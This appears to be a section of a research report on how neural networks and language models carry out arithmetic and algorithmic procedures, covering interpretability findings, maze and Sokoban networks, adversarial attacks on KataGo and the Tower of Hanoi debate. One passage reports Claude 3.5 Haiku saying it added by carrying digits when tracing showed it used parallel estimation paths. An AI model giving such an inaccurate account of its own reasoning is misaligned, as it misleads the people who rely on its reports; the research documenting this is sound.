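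Inspecting the network also revealed the procedure before the test scores did. The trigonometric circuit formed between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still did badly on new pairs. Its scores on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as training removed the interfering memorised answers that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

The network has a general rule for its task, but it can't use the rule on numbers above 112. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own input vector, and no vector exists for a larger number such as 500, so extra memory would not help.

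Researchers may also fail to recognise a rule that a network has learned. Similar networks learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but for some time their activations looked too disorderly to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they looked disorderly because researchers had analysed multiplication with a mathematical tool suited to addition. A more suitable tool showed that the networks use the same clock, applied to logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5 (2 × 6 = 12 = 7 + 5).

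### Rough size and last digit

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their procedures are less tidy. Llama3-8B represents every number up to 1,000 as one token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens. Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the later layers then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for accurate results.

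Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the result has a 5 in the tens place, or when the two numbers are equal, which makes the answer to a subtraction 0. Each pattern adds a little to the score of the right answer, and together they usually give it the highest score. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to such patterns, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

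They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On problems that fit the pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by only 29 percentage points on average, because other patterns still favoured the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was weaker, so a shortage of matching patterns doesn't explain the errors. These results fit neither of the adding devices from the first section, because the model doesn't work through columns and its errors don't look like missing entries in a table.

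In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, and published the result in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online interpretability series. They trained a substitute network that imitates the model using units called *features*, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and then followed how each feature influenced the others.

The calculation runs along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for "the sum is about 92". The other finds the last digit, with "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activating "the sum ends in 5". The answer is 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. Neither path needs an explicit carry, but the estimate must be within five of the true sum, or the answer will be off by ten.

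To check this account, the researchers reversed the activity of individual features. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warned against reading too much into such results. Reversing features on the rough path did not affect the last-digit path, so the two paths are separate.

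A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows that the model uses the 6-and-9 feature for much more than written sums. For example, the feature is active when the model predicts that a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is from 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. So the model can reuse parts of its procedure widely, even though the whole procedure isn't the school method.

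The memorised digit pairs also reflect a limit on what one unit can do in one step. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose a unit for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals are positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same positive amount, because the same four digits contribute. At least one of them must therefore be positive, which makes the unit active for a sum that isn't 5. The network needs an intermediate step to avoid this, and the digit pairs provide it.

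### Heuristics or a general rule

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that three mid-sized language models also add by a version of the clock procedure. These models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a circular position with a measure of size. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same set of circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, for calculations with months, weekdays and hours.

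These accounts overlap with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 responds to one position on a circle with a period of 10. Anthropic's researchers saw their features as essentially precise and rough versions of the clock method, although some, such as a feature for sums that begin with 95, don't fit on any circle. Even a perfect set of circles couldn't distinguish 95 from 195 without a separate estimate of size, because all six periods divide 100. To add much longer numbers, the model would have to carry from one block of digits to the next, which the table machine had no way to do.

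There is little evidence on whether larger models use more general procedures. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same mechanism in Llama3-70B as in Llama3-8B, although the larger model is almost nine times the size. Switching off the relevant neurons had a somewhat clearer effect than in two older models, and they took this as a sign of a more developed bag of heuristics. Both Llama models got 97% of additions right, but on multiplication the smaller model got 84% right and the larger 99%. The shared mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found is more general, but they found it in a model with only eight billion parameters. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

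Nikankin and colleagues cautioned that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the sum digit by digit from the left. This order is awkward because each digit depends on a carry from columns the model has not yet written. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, which together contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The carry is the whole part of 1.51, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full sum is 651.

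Wen and colleagues propose that the network holds a noisy estimate of this number, 1.51, and rounds it down. Noise would rarely change the result at 1.51, but it could easily push 1.02 below 1 and lose the carry. With a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, it would do so about a third of the time. The model's errors do cluster near whole numbers and are usually off by one. Probes could also read the correct digit from the same vector that led the model to write a wrong one. On this account, Qwen3-4B has something close to the column rule, but its carry step is unreliable for some sums.

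### Two networks of the same size

Multiplication provides the clearest example of an algorithm limit. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained identical small networks in different ways to multiply two four-digit numbers. Standard training used only problems and answers. Training with *implicit chain of thought* started with examples that included the worked steps, and the researchers removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data until none were left. Both networks then had to answer without writing any steps.

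| Network | Training | Products fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Standard | About 1% |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | Standard | About 1% |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Worked steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Standard, plus practice at predicting running totals | 99% |

The training set contained 80,800 problems, about a thousandth of all pairs of four-digit numbers. The networks were tested on 1,000 other problems, so the successful ones could not have relied on memorised products.

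Column multiplication adds the digit products in each column to the carry from the previous column. In 12 × 34, the rightmost column is 2 × 4 = 8. The next is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The last is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the result is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten products. The standard network learned the three rightmost digits and the leftmost one, but never the four in between. It still got 81% of all digits right, so digit accuracy is a poor measure of whether a network can do the whole calculation.

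Inspection of the successful network revealed a mechanism that the standard network lacked. Each attention head in the first layer attends to one pair of digits at a time and stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer collects the products it needs for the next digit. Probes could read the running total of a column far more accurately from this network than from the standard one. When the researchers changed one digit of the input, the middle digits of the standard network's output did not change as they should.

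Based on these findings, the researchers kept the standard training data but also trained some of the attention heads to predict the running total at each step. With this change, the small network reached 99% accuracy without any worked steps.

A network with the same layers, width and number of steps solved the task and differed only in its weights, so the standard network's resources must have been sufficient. In both successful methods, training also included information about the procedure, as expected from the definition of an algorithm limit.

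Bai and colleagues say that scaling does not help, but they cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning, so a much larger network may mostly succeed. The experiment also covers only four-digit numbers, so it is not evidence that the successful network could multiply longer ones.

Bai and colleagues' explanation, that connections between distant digits are hard to learn, is also open to dispute. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these distances arise only because transformers read numbers as a single line. If the products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But that network has a different design, so its success doesn't change the comparison between two identical transformers.

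### What a recovered mechanism can predict

Knowing a network's mechanism can show where errors will occur. Wen and colleagues identify sums whose carry is close to a threshold as error-prone, which counting digits alone would not reveal. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, reverse-engineered a one-layer network that handles the digits of a sum in parallel. They found and explained a rare kind of problem on which it did badly.

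Predicting that a network will succeed beyond the cases tested is harder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general circuit justifies trust in new cases only as long as the network keeps using it and it controls the output. A good internal representation is not enough to ensure success. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic and could read the last digit of each input number from its activations, but they found hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. Even when the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

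Most accounts also leave out part of the computation. The 96% figure for Llama3-8B comes from problems that the model already solved, so it provides little evidence about how the model fails. Anthropic's substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The original diagrams did not explain how attention determines what to carry from one position to another, though a later paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread began to explain this.

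A model may also use a different procedure when it writes out its steps. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but their tracing had found that it used the parallel paths instead. If the model writes those steps before it answers, however, it does use the carry in the calculation, and each pass has to add only two digits and a carry. A network that relies on heuristics within a single pass could therefore still add long numbers by a general rule, provided that it has learned to write out the steps and makes few mistakes.

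## Specialised networks given larger problems and more computation

Bai and colleagues kept a network's resources fixed and changed its training, whereas the added-resource test keeps the training fixed and adds resources. This test is easiest to run on small networks built for one task, because the experimenter knows exactly which problems the networks were trained on and can choose a design that can use more computation after training.

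### Mazes and running sums

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested networks that apply the same block of four layers repeatedly. Each pass, called an iteration, uses the same weights, so an experimenter can add iterations without retraining. One task was to compute running sums modulo 2. The network receives a string of bits and must output, at each position, 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. Another task was to mark the shortest path through a maze.

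The networks trained on 32-bit strings with about ten iterations. With the same number of iterations, they got only 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings right, but with more iterations they got over 90%. Ordinary networks, in which every layer has its own weights, never got above 53%, even with as many as 528 layers. The gain was smaller on mazes. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%.

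Running these networks for much longer made them worse. A maze network could mark the correct path and then corrupt it a few iterations later. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and suspected that the network was losing information about the problem. The original design took in the maze only at the start. After that, the block received only its own previous output, in which errors could build up.

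Their new design, *recall*, gives the block a fresh copy of the problem at every iteration. They also changed the training. The network runs for a random number of iterations and is then trained to reach the solution from there within another random number of iterations. This discourages behaviour that works only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

| Task | Training size | Test size | Solved |
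|---|---|---|---|
| Running sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% |
| Mazes | 9×9 | 59×59 | 97% |
| Mazes | 9×9 | 201×201 | 74% |

Without recall, the networks solved almost none of the 512-bit strings and failed on the 59×59 mazes. The 74% figure understates the result, because the solutions to 20 of the 100 largest mazes had only one wrong pixel out of 166,464. Training used at most 30 iterations, while the 512-bit strings took about 200 and the 201×201 mazes about 2,000.

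Long strings need many iterations because of the network's design. Each layer combines a position only with its immediate neighbours, and the new block has five layers, so information travels at most five positions per iteration. In 30 iterations it can travel about 150 positions, but the last output for a 512-bit string depends on the first bit. The network therefore needs at least about 100 iterations to solve such strings reliably, whatever its weights. With 30 iterations it has too little computation, and the same weights succeed when given more.

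Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the procedure depended on its starting activations. They ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then switched the input to a different maze without resetting the activations. The network solved the new maze. A network without recall would have kept the solution to the old one.

### Mazes with loops

All these mazes had exactly one route between any two points, and the starting point was always a dead end. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested the maze network of Bansal and colleagues on mazes that varied in these features as well as in size. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99. But when the starting point could have several open neighbours, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on, fell from 100% to 72%,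 and more iterations did not help. Its accuracy also dropped quickly when the mazes contained loops, and its output stopped changing after 30 iterations.

The failures on loops suggest that the network learned dead-end filling, a simple method for solving mazes without loops. The method fills in every dead end, then every dead end this creates, until only the route from start to finish remains. Larger mazes need more rounds of filling, but the rule stays the same. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in place, and the network also left loops in its answers. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes.

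The network's behaviour doesn't fully match dead-end filling, which would work from a starting point with several neighbours. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network learned the method only approximately. When they retrained networks with even a small share of looped mazes, the networks did much better on such mazes.

The same weights are therefore limited by resources on large mazes and by their algorithm on mazes with loops. If researchers had varied only the size of the mazes, they would have concluded that the network could solve mazes in general.

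Similar experiments exist for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) matched the number of loops to the length of the problem during training and did not show the networks any intermediate steps. On tasks such as parity, copying and binary addition, the networks solved longer problems than they were trained on when run for more loops. All of these tasks have a known solution that repeats one simple operation, so the results don't show that extra loops would help where no such solution exists.

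### A Sokoban player on larger boards

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network with 1.29 million parameters. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. It learned to play through reinforcement learning on 10×10 boards with four boxes, without being programmed to search or plan.

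An experimenter can give a Sokoban-playing network "thinking steps" by showing it the same board several times before letting it move. Six thinking steps increased its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, but beyond 16 steps the rate fell slightly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also found that thinking steps helped on both medium and hard levels. The levels that the network solved only with thinking steps tended to have long solutions. On those levels, without the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

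The network had also learned to gain some of this time by itself, sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box even though every move carried a small penalty. Its plan, as measured by probes, improved faster during these circles than at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that the circles served the same purpose as those steps.

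Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace the network's output layer, which accepts only 10×10 boards, to test it on larger ones. They used a small readout that chose the same move as the original layer about 78% of the time, and left the network's other weights unchanged. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both directions, some with three to four times the area of the training boards. One solved level took 128 thinking steps, but on most sets of levels, using more than two to four steps brought no further gain.

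The researchers also built levels with a long zig-zag corridor. These levels are easy to understand but need a long path. The network solved them up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. Judged by the added-resource test alone, the network seems to have learned a procedure that does not cover large boards.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network and gave a different explanation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores its plan as maps of the board. For example, a high value on a square in the "right" map means a box on that square will go right. Certain weights extend a path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it so that another path can replace it. When the researchers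 stopped the maps that hold the plan from carrying information between steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining maps.

None of this depends on the size of the board, but the original path-extending weights were too weak to keep a long path stable. When the researchers multiplied those weights by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level.

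Under this report's definitions, the zig-zag failure is an algorithm limit, because it ended only when the weights changed. But the change was a single multiplier, which cannot contain instructions for finding a path, so the network must already have had the procedure. Its signal was too weak, and running it for longer could not fix that. Without the inspection, nobody would have had a reason to try that multiplier.

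### Go programs and deeper search

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses this output to explore continuations. Searching more adds computation without changing the weights, and it makes the program stronger in ordinary play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent plays poorly by normal standards, but it lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than in normal play. Human experts also learned the strategy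 and used it to beat strong programs.

Search relies on the network's estimates wherever it stops, so if the network misjudges the ring, the search may not detect the danger until it reaches the capture itself. This would explain why a huge increase in search helped only somewhat. A complete search would play perfectly with any network, but no computer could carry it out. At any practical amount of search, the flaw lies in how the network evaluates rings. One conjecture is that it passes information along connected stones by a method that fails when the stones form a loop, as dead-end filling does in a maze with loops.

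Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) had limited success in fixing such a flaw by retraining. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, they tested three defences, each against newly trained opponents.

| Defence | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A vision transformer in place of the usual network design | 78% |

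Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the new attacks were variants of the same ring strategy. Retraining therefore taught the networks to judge particular rings correctly, but not a general rule for judging rings. The third defence also makes it unlikely that the weakness comes only from KataGo's original design. These win rates come from opponents that searched for the worst case, so the networks could still be superhuman against everyone else.

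### Addition beyond the trained length

Researchers have often tested length generalisation on transformers that add numbers. Barman and colleagues took pretrained language models, trained them further on addition up to a fixed number of digits, then tested them on slightly longer numbers.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
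|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Random slips can't explain the first row. If Llama made errors at a constant rate per digit, it would still get roughly 90% of the 17-digit sums right.

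Part of the difficulty is matching the digits. To add column by column, a network has to pair units with units and tens with tens, but in ordinary text the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers. A *position encoding* tells a transformer where each token is. The "column positions" in the table come from Abacus, a scheme that labels each digit with its place within its own number. These labels contain no rule for adding or carrying, but they raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34%. The ordinary model's complete failure on those sums therefore does not show that it had learned nothing about carrying.

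McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, who introduced Abacus in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), got much further. They trained small transformers from scratch on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. They started the labels at a random value during training, so that training included the high labels that longer numbers need. Repeating the layers and feeding in the problem again each time, as in the maze networks, raised accuracy on numbers longer than those in training from 92.9% to 99.1%. Changing the position encoding requires retraining, so by the definitions used here these gains reveal algorithm limits in the earlier networks, although the missing part was a way to line up the digits.

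Another approach is to train a network to write its intermediate results, often called a *scratchpad*. Barman and colleagues trained small transformers to read up to 40 numbers and report, after each one, whether all the numbers so far were positive. Some networks learned only the answers, and others also learned to write the old state, the new number and the new state at every step. Writing the steps let the networks handle longer sequences, but accuracy still collapsed when the sequences grew long enough. Longer sequences also put tokens at positions the networks had never encountered, so the collapse may come from those positions rather than from the rule for updating the state. Hou and colleagues, who had proposed a similar format in 2024, reported that networks using it generalised robustly to longer addition and multiplication problems.

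A network can also learn all the parts of a procedure without learning to combine them. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks together with their component steps, such as multiplying by one digit and adding the results. The networks mastered every component but needed more examples to learn the full task than to learn all the components from scratch, about ten times as many on one task.

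### Stating the rule in the prompt

All the changes in the previous experiments required training, but a model can also be given the rule in words, without training. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive and told it to scan from left to right and switch its answer to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

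The digit-by-digit rule clearly improved addition only for Qwen3-32B. At 35 digits, the model got 39% of sums right with the rule, 26% when it answered directly, and 14% when it wrote out its own steps. Other models almost always did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two methods.

Even Qwen's gain did not come from following the rule. On sums of 5 to 50 digits, the model removed the last digits of both numbers correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but it wrote the correct new result digit in only 14.2% and the correct new carry in 49.4%. Always writing the same carry would have been right about as often. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 as the new result digit at every step. Those steps led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its written steps.

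A shortage of output tokens is an unlikely explanation, since the steps for a 35-digit sum contain about 1,900 digits plus labels and the cap was 7,168 tokens. But the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, which uses its training on long chains of thought, so the results show how the model follows a rule without using that training. In Lee's room-swapping test, which involved much longer chains, some newer models carried out a simple update a thousand times.

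### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Barman and colleagues expect that a model would fail gradually if it had learned the rule, so they take these collapses as a sign that the models never learned it. The column machine is a hypothetical counterexample, because it has the rule and still fails abruptly.

The running-sum networks show how a real network could fail in the same way. Suppose such a network has a perfect rule but is limited to 30 iterations. It can solve every string of up to about 150 bits. On a 170-bit string, it has to guess more than a dozen of the last answers because they depend on bits that are out of reach, so its accuracy on whole strings falls from 100% to nearly zero. More iterations restore its accuracy.

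The Sokoban network solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15 and none beyond, but it was not missing a procedure, since its path-finding mechanism worked on much larger boards once the signal was stronger. A signal that weakens gradually inside a network can cause this kind of sudden failure. For illustration, suppose a signal keeps 95% of its strength at each step and the next layer does not respond to anything below a tenth of the original strength. A path of 44 steps then works and a path of 45 fails (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.105 and 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099).

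A smooth decline in accuracy is also not evidence enough that a model has learned the rule. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell fairly smoothly as the sums got longer, as the premise would lead us to expect of a system that had the rule, but the carries it wrote down were no better than guesses. It may have added by some other method, but we cannot tell from the smooth decline which method it used or whether that method is general.

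A sudden drop in performance is more informative when the researcher can rule out the likely resource shortages. In the looped mazes, the network had ample iterations, the boards were no larger than those in training, and its output had stopped changing, so little besides the learned procedure could explain the failure. Llama's collapse at 16 digits is harder to interpret because a longer number also changes the positions of its digits and the number of carries the model has to track. Barman and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that their tests do not fully separate representing a longer number from applying the rule to it.

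## Deployed models given longer tasks: Tower of Hanoi and counting

Companies rarely publish the training data of the language models they sell, so outsiders usually can't tell which problems are longer than any the model was trained on. But outsiders can still make a simple task longer and see where a model begins to fail. Researchers have done this with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and with rows of identical letters that a model has to count. Accuracy drops steeply on both as the task gets longer, but written reasoning helps much less with counting than with Tower of Hanoi.

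### Apple's puzzles

Tower of Hanoi starts with *N* disks stacked on the first of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard recursive solution moves the top *N* − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other *N* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks take 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

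In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers let the Claude and DeepSeek models generate up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

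Accuracy fell to about zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size, which differed between models. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, although Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five. Models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles with reasoning switched off. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but models failed to solve the large ones with or without it.

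At first, the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got larger, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. This decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw it as a basic limit on how reasoning models scale.

They then put a solution procedure in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out, but the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. For Checker Jumping this is weak evidence, because the procedure was a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes them when they lead nowhere. Following it takes more work than writing down the solution. For Tower of Hanoi they supplied the recursive method described above. If the models had failed because they didn't know that method, the prompt should have helped.

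### Output length and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the tests. One objection was that the models had no room to write out the longer solutions. Lawsen estimated about ten tokens per move, so a full list for N disks takes about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens. That is 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, so a single list first exceeds the 64,000-token limit at 13 disks. The prompt also asked for complete lists of moves during the reasoning. A model that wrote the list once there and again in its answer would run out of room at 12 disks but not at 11.

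The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where listing every move takes about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move typically comes early, around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

In a second version of the objection, Lawsen argued that models stop early because a long list seems impractical. One model cut its answer short with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may well explain part of the drop in token use, but it does not explain an illegal move at position 40.

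Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat seats three, and that the original study had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on solvable crossings with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat and had little trouble with the small two-seat puzzles. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, probably because a four-seat boat allows a fixed routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated for 197 crossings in all. The puzzle with five pairs and three seats has very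 few valid solutions, and the model has to search for one. Failure on that puzzle is therefore weak evidence of a limit on how many steps a model can carry out. Gemini's success with 100 pairs shows that it could write nearly 200 correct moves when the pattern was simple.

Lawsen's last objection was to the form of the answer, a full list of moves. When asked instead for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were correct in nearly all of a small number of trials. They used fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for the puzzle are probably in the training data, and that letting a model use outside tools would not test whether it can carry out the steps itself.

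A recursive program works for any number of disks, so even a model that memorised it has stored a general method. But the computer running the program keeps track of every disk and writes the moves without error, so the program test shows only that the models could state the method. The Apple test shows that they could not reliably carry it out in writing. The two sides disagree more about what counts as reasoning than about what the models did. Lawsen concluded that the models' reasoning was intact, whereas Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out the steps as part of reasoning.

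### Slips that add up

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the output-length explanation directly. They asked Gemini for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached, and ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. Although each answer was short, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks, and often moved disks legally back and forth without making progress.

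This makes a shortage of output space an unlikely cause. An accumulation of small errors could still be the cause, because all 255 moves have to be right however many requests they are spread over. Splitting the task may even add errors, since the model has to work out from each new position how far the solution has got.

If a model's errors are independent and it never repairs one, its chance of solving the N-disk puzzle is the probability that it gets a single step right, raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1. The table shows this chance for two error rates. The higher rate, 0.67%, would produce the 18.2% accuracy that Shojaee and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1 with eight disks.

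| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one listing | Solved, with 0.1% errors per move | Solved, with 0.67% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | Almost never |

If a model makes an average of one error per thousand moves, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 77% at eight disks to 36% at ten and 2% at twelve. The procedure is the same throughout, but the solution takes sixteen times as many moves at twelve disks as at eight, and the model can make an error on any of them. At the higher rate, R1 would solve the nine-disk puzzle about once in 30 attempts, so a batch of 25 could easily contain no successes. The study found that R1 did collapse at nine disks.

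A constant error rate would also explain why the first wrong move comes so early. At 0.67% per move, half of all long attempts would go wrong within about 100 moves, whether the solution takes 1,023 moves or a million. Shojaee and colleagues correctly used the early errors to show that the models had not run out of room, but random slips would also produce early errors.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by running R1 at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token. R1 then failed completely at eight disks, and they concluded that sampling was not the main cause. But the most probable token can be wrong too. Repeated attempts at a puzzle are also nearly identical at temperature zero, so accuracy on that puzzle tends to be either 0% or 100%. If a model solves a puzzle in fewer than one in five attempts with random sampling,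 its attempt at temperature zero is likely to fail.

One of their observations does not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks starts by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. If the model were following the recursive method with occasional slips, it should get equally far on both puzzles. Individual runs vary a lot, so chance may explain some cases. If the pattern is systematic, the model must handle the opening differently when the puzzle is larger, perhaps because it abbreviates its reasoning. The drop in token use also suggests this, since random slips would not make the model write less.

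### How many steps a model can carry out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They ask how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to some level *s*. With a constant chance *p* of getting each step right, the answer is

H = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*.

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9% of steps right, it has the same chance on a 693-step task, and with 99.99%, on a task of about 6,900 steps. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the last two models, although one can do tasks ten times as long. On Tower of Hanoi, the tenfold difference allows only a little over three extra disks.

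To measure execution separately, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models they tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

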